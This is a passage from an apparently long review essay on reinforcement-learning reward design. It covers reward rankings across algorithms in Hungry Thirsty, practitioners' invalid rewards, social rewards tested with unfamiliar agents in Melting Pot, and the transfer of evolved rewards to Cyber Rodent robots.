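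To compare two contexts, they ranked the rewards in each and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 across different discount factors, and 0.11 across the two learning rates. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that 56% of reward pairs are in the same order in both contexts, which is little better than chance. Between algorithms, the highest tau was 0.25, for PPO and A2C, and the other five pairs of algorithms had values between −0.08 and 0.13.

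The best reward changed too. The table includes the original 75,000-step lives for comparison.

| Context | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 75,000-step life | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q-learning, 200-step episodes, $\gamma = 0.99$ | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q-learning, 200-step episodes, $\gamma = 0.5$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| PPO or A2C, 200-step episodes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

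With short episodes and $\gamma = 0.99$, the best reward no longer depended on whether the agent was thirsty. Episode length may not be the only reason, since Singh and colleagues scored each reward at its best learning rate and amount of exploration, while Booth and colleagues held those settings fixed. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the success measure itself, so a more elaborate reward isn't always an improvement.

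Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme reversals to check that they weren't due to chance. Averaged over 1,000 new runs, Q-learning agents trained with one reward were fed on about 24% of steps with $\gamma = 0.8$ but only 3% with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the original runs with another reward, DDQN agents were fed on 23% of steps and A2C agents on 0.01%. In 30 new runs, the figures were about 14% and 1.5%. The gap was still statistically significant but much smaller, as one would expect after picking the most extreme result from many noisy ones.

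### What 30 practitioners designed

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. Most were PhD students, and the rest were a postdoctoral researcher, master's students and advanced undergraduates. Participants chose the reward, algorithm and settings, and knew that the designers of the ten best agents would get a bonus. The first 12 struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

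A reward was valid if the best policy under it scored as well as the best policy under the success measure, for every placement of food and water. Booth and colleagues calculated these policies directly, so unlucky training could not make a reward look invalid.

| Result | Participants | Share (exact 95% binomial interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward invalid in at least one placement | 16 of 30 | 53% (34–72%) |
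| Final reward overfitted | 15 of 22 | 68% (45–86%) |

The 22 are those who tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easiest placement.

Most of the invalid rewards worked when food and water were close, and 25 of the 30 participants passed that easier test. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. It was valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but when they were in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay hungry and avoid thirst, much as the long-run planner did under B.

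Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was in itself and set its reward accordingly. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. A small reward for drinking, collected at every step, can therefore add up to more than a large one for occasional meals. All but one participant added incentives beyond the success measure, though every available algorithm could learn without them.

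The overfitting figure is less reliable than the one for invalid rewards. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted the final choice as overfitted if, under any of the three algorithms, an earlier reward kept agents fed for at least 20,000 more steps, or 2% of the million training steps. Participants tried about four rewards each, so the final choice was often compared with about three earlier rewards under three algorithms. That gave it around nine chances to be counted as overfitted, which could happen by luck. The test also didn't check whether the final reward had been better with the participant's own algorithm. Some cases were extreme, however. One participant rejected a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps in favour of one that kept them fed for 1,031.

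### Automatically generated rewards in unseen worlds

Automated methods such as the one in *$R^2E$* (2026) can repeat this trial and error many times. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes three systems in which language models write rewards as good as or better than those of human experts. The experts' rewards may be a low standard if experts often design invalid ones even for a small grid. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average generated candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs.

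When scores are noisy, picking the best of many candidates favours lucky ones. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, measured how much scores changed on fresh runs. The agents had to find keys and open doors in small grid puzzles, and the search adjusted 12 numbers that controlled extra rewards for seeing something new, picking up or dropping things, and opening doors or boxes. Three finalists from an evolutionary search scored between 0.68 and 0.71 at first, but between 0.50 and 0.60 in new runs. Three finalists from a random search scored between 0.51 and 0.61 at first, then 0.62 or 0.63 when retested. Lucky selection could explain the drop but not the rise, which may reflect differences between the two sets of runs.

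Metoyer then publicly registered the comparisons before training new agents on a puzzle that had not been used in the search. The score is the average success rate over all of training.

| Reward on the held-out puzzle | Average score | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Task reward plus a bonus for novelty | 0.06 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.30 | 0 of 20 |
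| Best from evolutionary search | 0.46 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed for the puzzle's key and locked door | 0.77 | 20 of 20 |

The evolved reward helped in a puzzle it had not been chosen for, although knowing which events mattered in that puzzle helped more. It did not protect against an exploit that was absent from the search, and learning collapsed once agents could reset their needs without penalty.

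Choosing rewards by their results in several worlds may help them work in others. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots in one world but scored each reward by how well the resulting policy did in 25 others. In those 25 worlds, two physical properties, such as mass and friction, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their usual values. They then tested the final policies in 100 unseen worlds from the same range.

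| Simulated robot | Original reward | Evolved reward | Original reward, trained in all 26 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

Performance mostly held up when one property went beyond the range used in the search, but fell sharply when both did. Each robot had only five trials. The gains may also come from selecting policies rather than from the rewards, because each generation trained up to 60 policies and the next started from whichever did best in the 25 worlds. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to repeat this selection with an unchanged reward to separate the two effects.

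A reward can also remain accurate in a new world while the policy trained on it fails there. *RoboScape-R* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to put a green pepper on a plate, then tested it with garlic. A reward based on the simulator's physical state still scored the new task correctly, but in the examples shown, the policy trained on that reward failed. Only the policy whose reward came from a learned model of the world succeeded.

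Metoyer's tests and those of Usaratniwart and colleagues changed the world but used PPO throughout, so they do not show whether the rewards would suit a different learning algorithm. That question was the more direct concern in Hungry Thirsty.

Researchers can catch some bad rewards before training any agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures whether a reward ranks sample behaviours in the same order as a person does. In a study with 11 people, again in Hungry Thirsty, access to this measure raised their success rate at choosing good rewards by 41%. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses the measure to discard rewards written by a language model for a racing game. The measure helps more with invalid rewards than with overfitted ones, since a reward can rank behaviours correctly and still be hard for a particular algorithm to learn from.

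### Does a toy grid exaggerate the problem?

Kendall's tau gives a pair of useless rewards as much weight as a pair of good ones. That makes it a poor measure to rely on if most of the 5,196 rewards are ones nobody would use and their order is mostly noise. Suppose the same 5% of rewards are best for two learners, but each learner's ranking is random within that group and within the rest. Only about 9.5% of all pairs contain one reward from each group, so tau would be about 0.095. That is close to the values Booth and colleagues found, even though the same rewards would be best for both learners.

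The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about how often a sensible reward fails with another learner. This objection applies less to the 107 rewards that practitioners wrote and proposed seriously, and their rankings were still mostly unrelated across algorithms. But with only ten runs for each algorithm, noise could have hidden some agreement.

The evidence that reversals can happen is much better, since the largest ones held up in many new runs. The grid may even lack some opportunities for overfitting that a larger world has, because its rewards have four numbers and can't refer to the agent's location. A larger world allows rewards for particular places, objects and movements. Metoyer's results suggest that a reward found by search can still be useful elsewhere, so researchers should measure the loss in each new setting instead of assuming it will be total.

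### Making the same check in a simulated ecology

An experimenter could check whether the coefficients in Bailey's surviving populations are overfitted by freezing their final values and training new populations with them, alongside populations that use the original coefficients and several other sets. The worlds should differ in where coins fall, how quickly plants grow and how long the Ents can live. The learners should differ in discount factor and learning rate, and some should give each Ent its own policy. Each combination would also need a newly trained starting policy, since a reward may suit the habits of one population.

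Testing ten sets of coefficients in four worlds with three learners, and repeating each combination ten times, would take 1,200 runs, compared with 126 in Bailey's main coins experiment. Recording how long each population lasts and how many Ents it supports, as well as whether it survives, would give more information from the same runs.

Freezing the coefficients tests the rewards that RULE produced, but RULE is meant to keep changing them. A coin reward near zero would work badly in a world where coins are vitamins, but RULE could still succeed there by raising the reward. A separate test should therefore leave updating on in every world and compare it with fixed rewards. For this to be a held-out test, the hand-set starting coefficients and step sizes would have to be the same in every world.

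## Melting Pot: social rewards tested among unfamiliar agents

A reward that works well may fail when the world, the learner or the agent's companions change. Bailey's Ents all shared one policy, so no Ent met one that had learned to behave differently. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, tests trained agents alongside unfamiliar ones. On average, agents rewarded for their whole group's success did worse in these tests than agents rewarded only for their own. This was true even in some games where the two had done equally well in training.

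### How agents come to depend on one another's habits

When several agents learn together, each one's companions are part of its environment. Suppose two foragers can eat only if they meet at the same bush and bend down a branch together, and there are three bushes. One pair might learn to meet at the left bush, and another pair, trained separately, at the middle one. Both pairs would have perfect training scores, but a forager from one pair couldn't eat with a forager from the other. If pairs are equally likely to settle on any of the three bushes, foragers from two separately trained pairs have only a one in three chance of going to the same bush.

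Agents can also fail with strangers because they never needed to defend themselves during training. If every forager in the training population shares food, none of them gets practice responding to one that takes food and never shares.

### Two social dilemmas

The games Cleanup and Harvest have become standard tests of cooperation. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) ran both with five agents on a grid, for 1,000 steps at a time.

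In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in a field. Apples grow only if a river some distance away is fairly clean, and waste keeps building up in it. An agent earns nothing while it cleans, and the apples it makes possible go mostly to those who stayed in the field. The river starts too dirty for any apples to grow, so there is nothing to eat unless agents clean it.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are close by. With three or more nearby, a picked apple has a 5% chance of returning at each step, an average wait of 20 steps. With only one nearby, the average wait is 200 steps, and with none the apple never returns. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples on each patch, but if one agent holds back, another may take the last apple.

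Agents in both games can also fine each other. A fine costs the sender 1 and the target 50.

Hughes and colleagues checked that the two games were real dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate and others to defect, then comparing their rewards. Everyone did better when all cooperated than when all defected, but an individual could gain by defecting. Ordinary selfish learners failed to cooperate in either game.

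### Inequity aversion

To change this, Hughes and colleagues borrowed a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who used it to explain why people in experiments often refuse unequal outcomes. If $N$ agents receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, agent $i$ values the result at

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

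The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for having less than others, which the paper compares to envy. The $\beta$ term penalizes it for having more, which the paper compares to guilt. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

Suppose three agents have eaten 6, 3 and 0 apples. The middle agent is 3 apples behind one agent and 3 ahead of the other, so its envy penalty is $\tfrac{5}{2} \times 3 = 7.5$ and its guilt penalty is $\tfrac{0.05}{2} \times 3 = 0.075$.

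| Apples eaten | Value with guilt only | Value with envy only | Value with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.775 | 6 | 5.775 |
| 3 | 2.925 | −4.5 | −4.575 |
| 0 | 0 | −22.5 | −22.5 |

The guilt penalty is small at each step, but it adds up over time. Because agents rarely eat at the same moment, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of recent rewards that fade over time, and charged the penalties at every step. If a total keeps 97.5% of its value from one step to the next, one extra apple adds $1 + 0.975 + 0.975^2 + \dots = 40$ to the sum of an agent's totals over time. For an agent that stays ahead of everyone else, the guilt from that apple comes to $0.05 \times 40 = 2$, twice the reward for eating it.

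Envy makes fines attractive. With five agents, an envious agent that is 10 behind one of the others loses 12.5 in reward at every step, so it gains immediately by giving up 1 to fine the leader 50.

Each penalty worked mainly in one game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to have two of them do most of the cleaning, and the group ate well. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent among five could stop the others from stripping the patches, but the group lost a great deal of its reward to fines.

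When Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. This is good evidence that inequity aversion helped by giving agents an immediate signal about a problem that develops slowly, much as a small reward for drinking helped the agents in Hungry Thirsty.

The modeller still had to make many choices. Hughes and colleagues set the weights on the same two games they used to report results, and someone would have to know what kind of dilemma was coming to choose between guilt and envy. There were also signs that the agents would have trouble with strangers. The paper describes guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it. Envy could also motivate harm rather than cooperation. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, though they gained none themselves.

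### Evolving the social reward

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used evolution to set the social part of the reward in the same two games. They replaced the inequity formula with a small neural network that takes in every player's recent rewards and produces an extra reward. The network has 14 adjustable numbers when there are five players.

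If each agent carries its own reward network, selection works against cooperation. Suppose one agent's network makes it clean the river, which lets each of the other four eat 20 apples while the cleaner eats none. Selection on individual success removes the network that fed everybody. Wang and colleagues avoided this by evolving policies and reward networks separately:

1. They drew five policies from a population of 50, and one reward network from a population of its own.
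2. The five agents played an episode, each learning from its own reward plus the extra reward from the shared network.
3. Each policy's fitness depended on its own agent's return, while the reward network's fitness depended on the total return of all five.
4. Over many episodes, fitter policies and networks replaced weaker ones, with small mutations to the networks.

In the example, the network that makes an agent clean now gets credit for all 80 apples.

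The alternative was to keep individual networks but match cooperative agents with one another, so that cleaners played with cleaners.

| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | No reward in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | By cooperativeness | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very good in both |
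| Shared by the group | Random | About as good as matched agents and as hand-set inequity aversion |

The controls show that neither matching nor individual networks could solve Cleanup alone. However, the shading on the published curves shows variation between agents within a population. Agents that train together are not independent repeats, so the shading gives little indication of how often a new population would reach the same result.

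The evolved networks differed between games. In Cleanup, agents roughly just needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network had two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think may have stopped others from overharvesting. They take this difference as a reason to evolve such weights instead of setting them by hand. The difference is also a reason to doubt that either network would work in the other game.

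Evolution removed the need to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but Wang and colleagues still chose the network's inputs and decided to select it by group return. Cooperation is less surprising if the designer rewards networks for producing it. The networks had to work with many combinations of policies, which protects against fitting one group. But those policies all came from the same population, and everyone in an episode had the same social reward, so the experiments didn't test agents with strangers who had different goals.

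### Substrates, background populations and scores

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes tests that keep a game's physical surroundings the same but change the other agents in it. The substrate is the physical part of the game (the map, the objects and the rules). The agents being tested, called the focal population, can train on the substrate for as long as their designers like. They are then tested with a background population of trained agents, or bots, that they have never met. A substrate plus a background population makes a scenario, and the focal agents can't learn during a scenario.

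The first version had 21 substrates, including a seven-player Clean Up and a sixteen-player Harvest, and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an enlarged version with over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, which allows players to have different roles.

Some scenarios put a few strangers among a majority of focal agents (resident mode). Others do the reverse (visitor mode), often to see whether the focal agents can pick up local customs. A third kind fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, agents trained with the OPRE algorithm did well together but badly when grouped with copies of themselves, because some had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

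The basic result of a scenario is the average return of the $m$ focal players:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Leibo and colleagues average the focal players' rewards, then rescale the average so that the worst agent they tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose three focal players join four bots in Clean Up and collect 20, 30 and 40 apples. Their average is 30, not counting the bots' apples. If the worst agent averages 10 and the best 60, the score is $(30 - 10)/(60 - 10) = 0.4$.

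An agent that acts at random often sets the bottom of the scale, and an "exploiter", which trains selfishly on the test scenario itself, often sets the top score of 1. Exploiters failed in Clean Up and the open version of Harvest because they learned selfishly, so a score of 1 does not always mean that an agent played well.

### Selfish and prosocial training

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms. Each had a selfish version, in which agents learned from their own rewards, and a prosocial version, in which they shared rewards so that each learned to maximise the group's average. The score always used the individual rewards from the game, so prosocial agents were scored on a different reward from the one they were trained on.

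| | Selfish training | Prosocial training |
|---|---|---|
| All test scenarios | Better on average | Worse on average |
| Stag Hunt, Bach or Stravinsky (two of the three algorithms) | Better with strangers | Similar in training, closer to random with strangers |
| Clean Up | No better than random | The only agents significantly better than random |
| Average return of the bots | Lower | Higher |

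The payoffs in Stag Hunt help explain the loss. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each. A player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets 0. If a share $p$ of partners hunt stag, hunting stag is worth $4p$ on average, so it beats hunting hare only when $p$ is above one half. In a prosocial population everyone learns to hunt stag, so $p$ is close to 1, but the same policy earns nothing among hare hunters. Melting Pot also removes the player with the lower payoff for 200 of the 1,000 steps, which adds to the loss.

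In Clean Up, the reward for eating gives a selfish agent no reason to leave the field and clean, while a shared reward makes cleaning worthwhile. But shared rewards can also make learning harder, since an agent may be rewarded for apples it did nothing to produce. Leibo and colleagues say such "lazy agent" problems are why prosocial agents trained poorly in some games that needed close teamwork. Part of the prosocial agents' disadvantage is therefore a failure to learn that would have happened even without unfamiliar agents.

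The bots' returns further complicate the ranking, because prosocial agents scored lower themselves but on average raised the returns of the bots they played with. Whether prosocial training "failed" therefore depends on whose success the experimenter wants to measure. In Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly, prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' returns but made them slightly less equal, probably because some bots found a prosocial agent to exploit and others didn't.

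These comparisons rest on one training run for each algorithm and game, so individual results could change with a new run. The prosocial agents pooled their rewards, so the comparisons also don't test inequity aversion or the evolved networks. Inequity-averse agents might do better, since envy gives them a reason to punish cheats. But Hughes and colleagues let their agents see everyone's recent rewards, and Melting Pot's scenarios do not provide that information, so a policy that relied on it would have to act without it among strangers.

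A result from a Melting Pot game may not involve unfamiliar agents. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of communication between agents, used four of the games, gave the agents a single shared reward, and left out the test scenarios. Its agents beat an ordinary learning algorithm, but the result is evidence about teamwork among agents that trained together.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to build agents that cooperate with strangers. The competition used Clean Up and three other games, in which players plant berries, claim territory or face repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Teams could study 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 others with bots the teams had not seen. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best earlier baseline.

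The winning team hardly used learning. It wrote separate rules for each game, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers, and improved the rules by watching what went wrong. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, which their average scores don't show.

High-scoring teams also tended to be bad for the background players. In one video of the territory game, two focal agents kill the only background player and then divide the land peacefully. The scoring encourages this. Suppose three players could split land worth 30 equally, for 10 each. If the two focal players remove the third and take 15 each, their score rises by half, while the total stays at 30 and the background player gets nothing. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams by focal return alone.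 Leibo and colleagues had already proposed measuring the effect on background players as a secondary result.

The final test was also not fully independent, because 12 of its 51 scenarios had already influenced which agents the teams submitted. For ten days, teams received scores on those 12 and could revise their agents in response, and their final entries had to come from that phase or the one before. The organisers also built the hidden scenarios from the same classes as the public ones, and later suspected that the two sets were too similar.

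Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to estimate each entry's social abilities. They kept seven of the labels for what each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Some low-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and conventions than some high-scoring ones. The best entries also had a higher "base chance" $\rho$, which is meant to be the probability of success in a scenario with no social demands. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have gained their advantage where cooperation wasn't needed.

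The base chance, $\rho$, is weak evidence for this. In Tešić and colleagues' model, the expected score is a product of seven factors, one for each label. A factor equals the entry's ability if the scenario has that demand and $\rho$ if it doesn't. In a scenario with no demands, the expected score is $\rho^7$, or about 0.48 when $\rho = 0.9$. Because many demands appear in only a few scenarios, $\rho$ affects almost every score, and an entry that did well for any reason would tend to have a high $\rho$. Tešić and colleagues mention general competence as a possible explanation. The bots' low returns are more direct evidence that winning entries did not cooperate with strangers.

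### Language-model agents

The contest's successor applied the same kind of test to agents built on large language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses Concordia, a simulator in which such agents interact through text. *M3-BENCH* (2026) also evaluates language-model agents in mixed-motive games, where players' interests partly conflict, and assesses how they play as well as the outcome. It is harder to establish that a partner is unfamiliar to these agents, because a language model's training data may describe the prisoner's dilemma and its usual strategies even if the model has never played against that partner.

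*Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a paper on social simulation, argues that researchers should use mixed-motive games to train agents as well as to test them. It recommends lasting reputations, because resetting the world after every episode removes the pressure that creates social structure. Melting Pot's episodes do reset, usually after 1,000 steps, so an agent that cheats a stranger faces the consequences only until the episode ends. A population like Bailey's, which continues without resets, would be better for studying them. The paper also warns that agents with their own interests may develop social mechanisms that aren't human ones, so success with artificial strangers would not replace tests with people.

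### Who chooses the strangers

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot's bots, usually by choosing a behaviour and then writing a reward to produce it. For more complicated behaviour, they trained a bot to pursue several goals and wrote a short program to switch between them. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning. They ran each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected it if it didn't behave as intended.

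Building each bot for a known purpose makes the tests easier to interpret, but it also removes many of the surprises that real strangers would bring. The designers did train some "free" bots on the game's own reward, but typically left them out of the final scenarios. A focal population that passes has coped with unfamiliar bots whose kinds of behaviour the designers had thought to include.

Which training reward looks better can depend on the mix of bots. In Stag Hunt, if a quarter of the partners hunt stag, an agent that always hunts stag averages 1 and one that always hunts hare averages 2. If three quarters of the partners hunt stag, the stag hunter averages 3 and the hare hunter still averages 2. The lower average for prosocial agents therefore partly reflects how many uncooperative bots the designers included, and does not show that selfish training is better among strangers in general.

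The case for Melting Pot is that it exposes failures that don't show up in training scores. Its scenarios cover many kinds of conflict, every algorithm faces the same bots, and anyone can inspect the tests or add to them. In Stag Hunt, the prosocial agents looked as good as the selfish ones until they met unfamiliar agents, and even an imperfect set of these was enough to reveal the difference. One clear failure refutes the claim that a reward works with all other agents, provided the agent might plausibly encounter behaviour like the bot's.

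Passing the test supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose the test covers the behaviour of 70% of the strangers an agent will eventually meet, and the agent succeeds with 90% of those. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how it does with the strangers the test left out. Publishing the scenarios can make the result less reliable, since designers may tune their agents to them, as the contest winners did with the public set.

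Having different people build the unfamiliar agents would help more. Leibo and colleagues mention the earlier tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which strategies from different research groups played one another. The contest could have done something similar by mixing agents from its 23 finalists. Each team's agents would then have faced agents from the other 22 teams, although all of them would have been built to win the same contest.

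## Cyber Rodent: evolved rewards moved from simulation to robots

The strangers in Melting Pot were simulated. In the 2000s, researchers working with the neuroscientist Kenji Doya in Japan evolved rewards in a simulator, then had small wheeled robots learn with them. The robots learned about as well as their simulated counterparts. This is encouraging for the few rewards they tried, but it doesn't show whether researchers can use the simulator to distinguish a good reward from a better one.

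### The robot and its simulator

Elfwing's doctoral thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), describes the Cyber Rodent, a rat-like robot 22 cm long. It has two wheels, a camera, and a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs so that it can recharge. Two robots "mate" by exchanging genotypes, the lists of numbers that evolution works on, over infrared.

The project had only four robots, which is too few for evolution. Elfwing therefore put a group of virtual agents inside each robot and let them take turns controlling it. Most of the experiments ran in a Matlab simulator that mimicked the robots and their surroundings. The robots were fairly easy to mimic because coloured lights marked the things they had to recognise, and an onboard chip picked out patches of colour. A learner could use quantities such as the distance to a light instead of a full camera image.

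The researchers used a simulator mainly to save time. A later study in the same simulated world, *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014), ran 70 experiments of 1,000 generations each. Each generation had 80 agents that lived for 288 seconds each. Even without stopping to recharge, four real robots would have needed about 67 days for one such experiment and nearly 13 years for all 70.

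### What evolved and what the designers fixed

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, evolved agents that had to find batteries and mates. Each agent's life worked as follows:

1. A small neural network with inherited weights chose between foraging and mating, based on what the agent could see and how much energy it had.
2. The chosen behaviour had its own learning module, which picked an action and learned from the reward. The learning algorithm was Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning.
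3. When two agents mated, each had a chance of producing offspring that depended on its energy at that moment.
4. The offspring inherited a genotype but had to learn to forage and mate from scratch.

Evolution set the weights of the network that chose between two behaviours, the settings of the learning algorithm, and the shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for progress towards a goal. The designers fixed the behaviours and their goals, the learning algorithm, and the rules for energy and mating. Agents were therefore given the goal of getting batteries, and evolution shaped how they learned to get them.

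There was no score for ranking the agents, so success meant reproducing, much as in Ackley and Littman's world. Elfwing compared this method with ordinary artificial evolution, in which a central program selects the best agents, and the two gave similar results in simulation.

The learning setting $\tau$ controls how often an agent tries actions that look worse than the best one it knows. It quickly evolved to 0, so agents stopped trying such actions. Another setting, $\lambda$, controls how far back a reward gives credit to earlier actions. Ignoring discounting, an action taken ten steps before a reward gets 35% of the credit with $\lambda = 0.9$ but almost none with $\lambda = 0.3$. Across 20 simulated runs, agents that mated more often tended to have lower values of $\lambda$. Elfwing's explanation is that an agent with good shaping rewards learns at once whether a step was useful, so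 it has less need to pass credit back from the final reward.

These settings and the shaping rewards therefore suit each other. A learner that explored more or passed credit further back might do best with different shaping rewards, as the experiments with Hungry Thirsty suggest. Elfwing also found that the shaping rewards for mating differed between runs, which is another reason not to treat them as a measure of mating's value.

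### Moving a reward or moving a policy

An experimenter can move the results of a simulation to a robot either as a finished policy, which the robot follows, or as a reward function, which the robot uses to learn its own policy.

If the camera on the real robot points 10 degrees further left than the one in the simulator, a battery straight ahead appears to be off to the right. A policy copied from the simulator then steers slightly wrong on every approach, and the jaw may miss. A robot that learns from scratch gets no reward for a miss, so it can learn to correct for the camera. But it has to practise on real hardware, where each attempt takes time and drains the robot's own battery.

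Elfwing's thesis describes an older experiment in which copied policies did perform worse at first. Floreano and Mondada evolved neural networks that steered a small round robot called Khepera through a looping maze, then moved the networks to Koala, a much larger robot with a different arrangement of sensors. Performance took about 30 further generations to recover. Both robots were real, so a faulty simulator could not have caused the drop.

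The Cyber Rodent experiments include both kinds of transfer. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2008), the shaping rewards evolved together with the learning settings for a foraging task, without mating. The first row of the table is a 2005 experiment that the thesis also covers.

| Experiment | Evolved in simulation | Moved to hardware | Robots | Result on hardware |
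|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A rule for choosing between ready-made behaviours, and recharging times | The evolved genotypes, followed by about 10 more generations | 3 | Average number of batteries captured rose significantly on every robot |
| 2007 | The choosing network, shaping rewards and learning settings | The best solutions | 2 | Foraging and mating learned about as well as in simulation |
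| 2008 | Shaping rewards and learning settings | The best solution for foraging | 1 | No significant difference in learning from simulation |

The 2005 experiment moved a finished rule for choosing actions from simulation to robots. The rise in captured batteries shows that evolution could continue on the robots, but not that the transfer went smoothly. Performance might have fallen after the transfer and then recovered, as it did on Koala.

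The later two test reward transfer, since the robots learned to forage or mate with rewards that had evolved in simulation. Elfwing suggests that evolving shaping rewards and learning settings together could effectively bridge the gap between simulation and hardware. Bai and colleagues go slightly further and credit these methods with policies that are robust to the move from simulation to reality. However, the robots received a way of learning a policy rather than a finished policy.

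Bai and colleagues also criticise these methods as inefficient, because each generation discards what the previous one learned. Starting over may have helped the rewards transfer to robots. When each agent starts from scratch, evolution favours rewards that help beginners learn, and a robot just moved from the simulator is also a beginner. If agents had inherited trained policies, evolution could have favoured rewards that only helped agents that already knew how to forage.

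### How much the robot trials establish

As with Palak's maps, "no significant difference" is weak evidence with few trials. Suppose simulated robots take 100 attempts on average to learn to forage, with a standard deviation of 30. With five runs in simulation and five on hardware, real robots could take 40% longer to learn without the difference reaching significance.

The size of the benefit on hardware is also uncertain. In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The best evolved solution improved early performance more than tenfold and reached a reliable policy over 60 times faster. But the mountain car exists only in simulation, so these figures don't show how much the same method would speed up learning on a real robot.

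The evolved rewards were unusually safe to move from simulation to robots because the researchers used potential-based shaping, which can't change which policy is best. If a shaping reward evolved for simulated batteries is slightly wrong for real ones, the robot may learn more slowly, but its goal is still to capture the battery. The slowdown could be severe, since with $\tau = 0$ the robot has little chance of trying an action that its rewards wrongly discourage. RULE's coefficients lack this protection because they set the goals themselves. The Cyber Rodent results are therefore evidence that rewards that guide learning can still work after being moved to hardware, but much weaker evidence about rewards that define an agent's goals.

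Elfwing names hardware validation as the main unrealised goal of the thesis. The products of evolution had been tested on the robots, but the full process, with agents learning, mating and evolving for many generations, had run only in simulation. The two main obstacles were keeping the robots charged and the time needed for learning and evolution.

Elfwing and Doya later used the earlier transfers to justify working only in simulation. Their simulated colonies sometimes split into two types. "Foragers" always went for a battery when they could see one, while "trackers" with enough energy followed a potential mate and waited for it to turn round. In the colony they analysed most closely, the two types did equally well when about a quarter of the agents were foragers.

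That balance depends on much more than whether a robot can learn to catch a battery. The foragers' advantage was that they had slightly more energy when they mated, averaging 0.81 of the maximum against 0.77 for the trackers. If the simulated batteries held slightly too much energy, or the simulated robots saw each other's tail-lamps slightly too well, the balance among real robots might be different, or one type might disappear. The earlier trials with one or two robots could not have shown this.

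### Evolving rewards on the robots themselves

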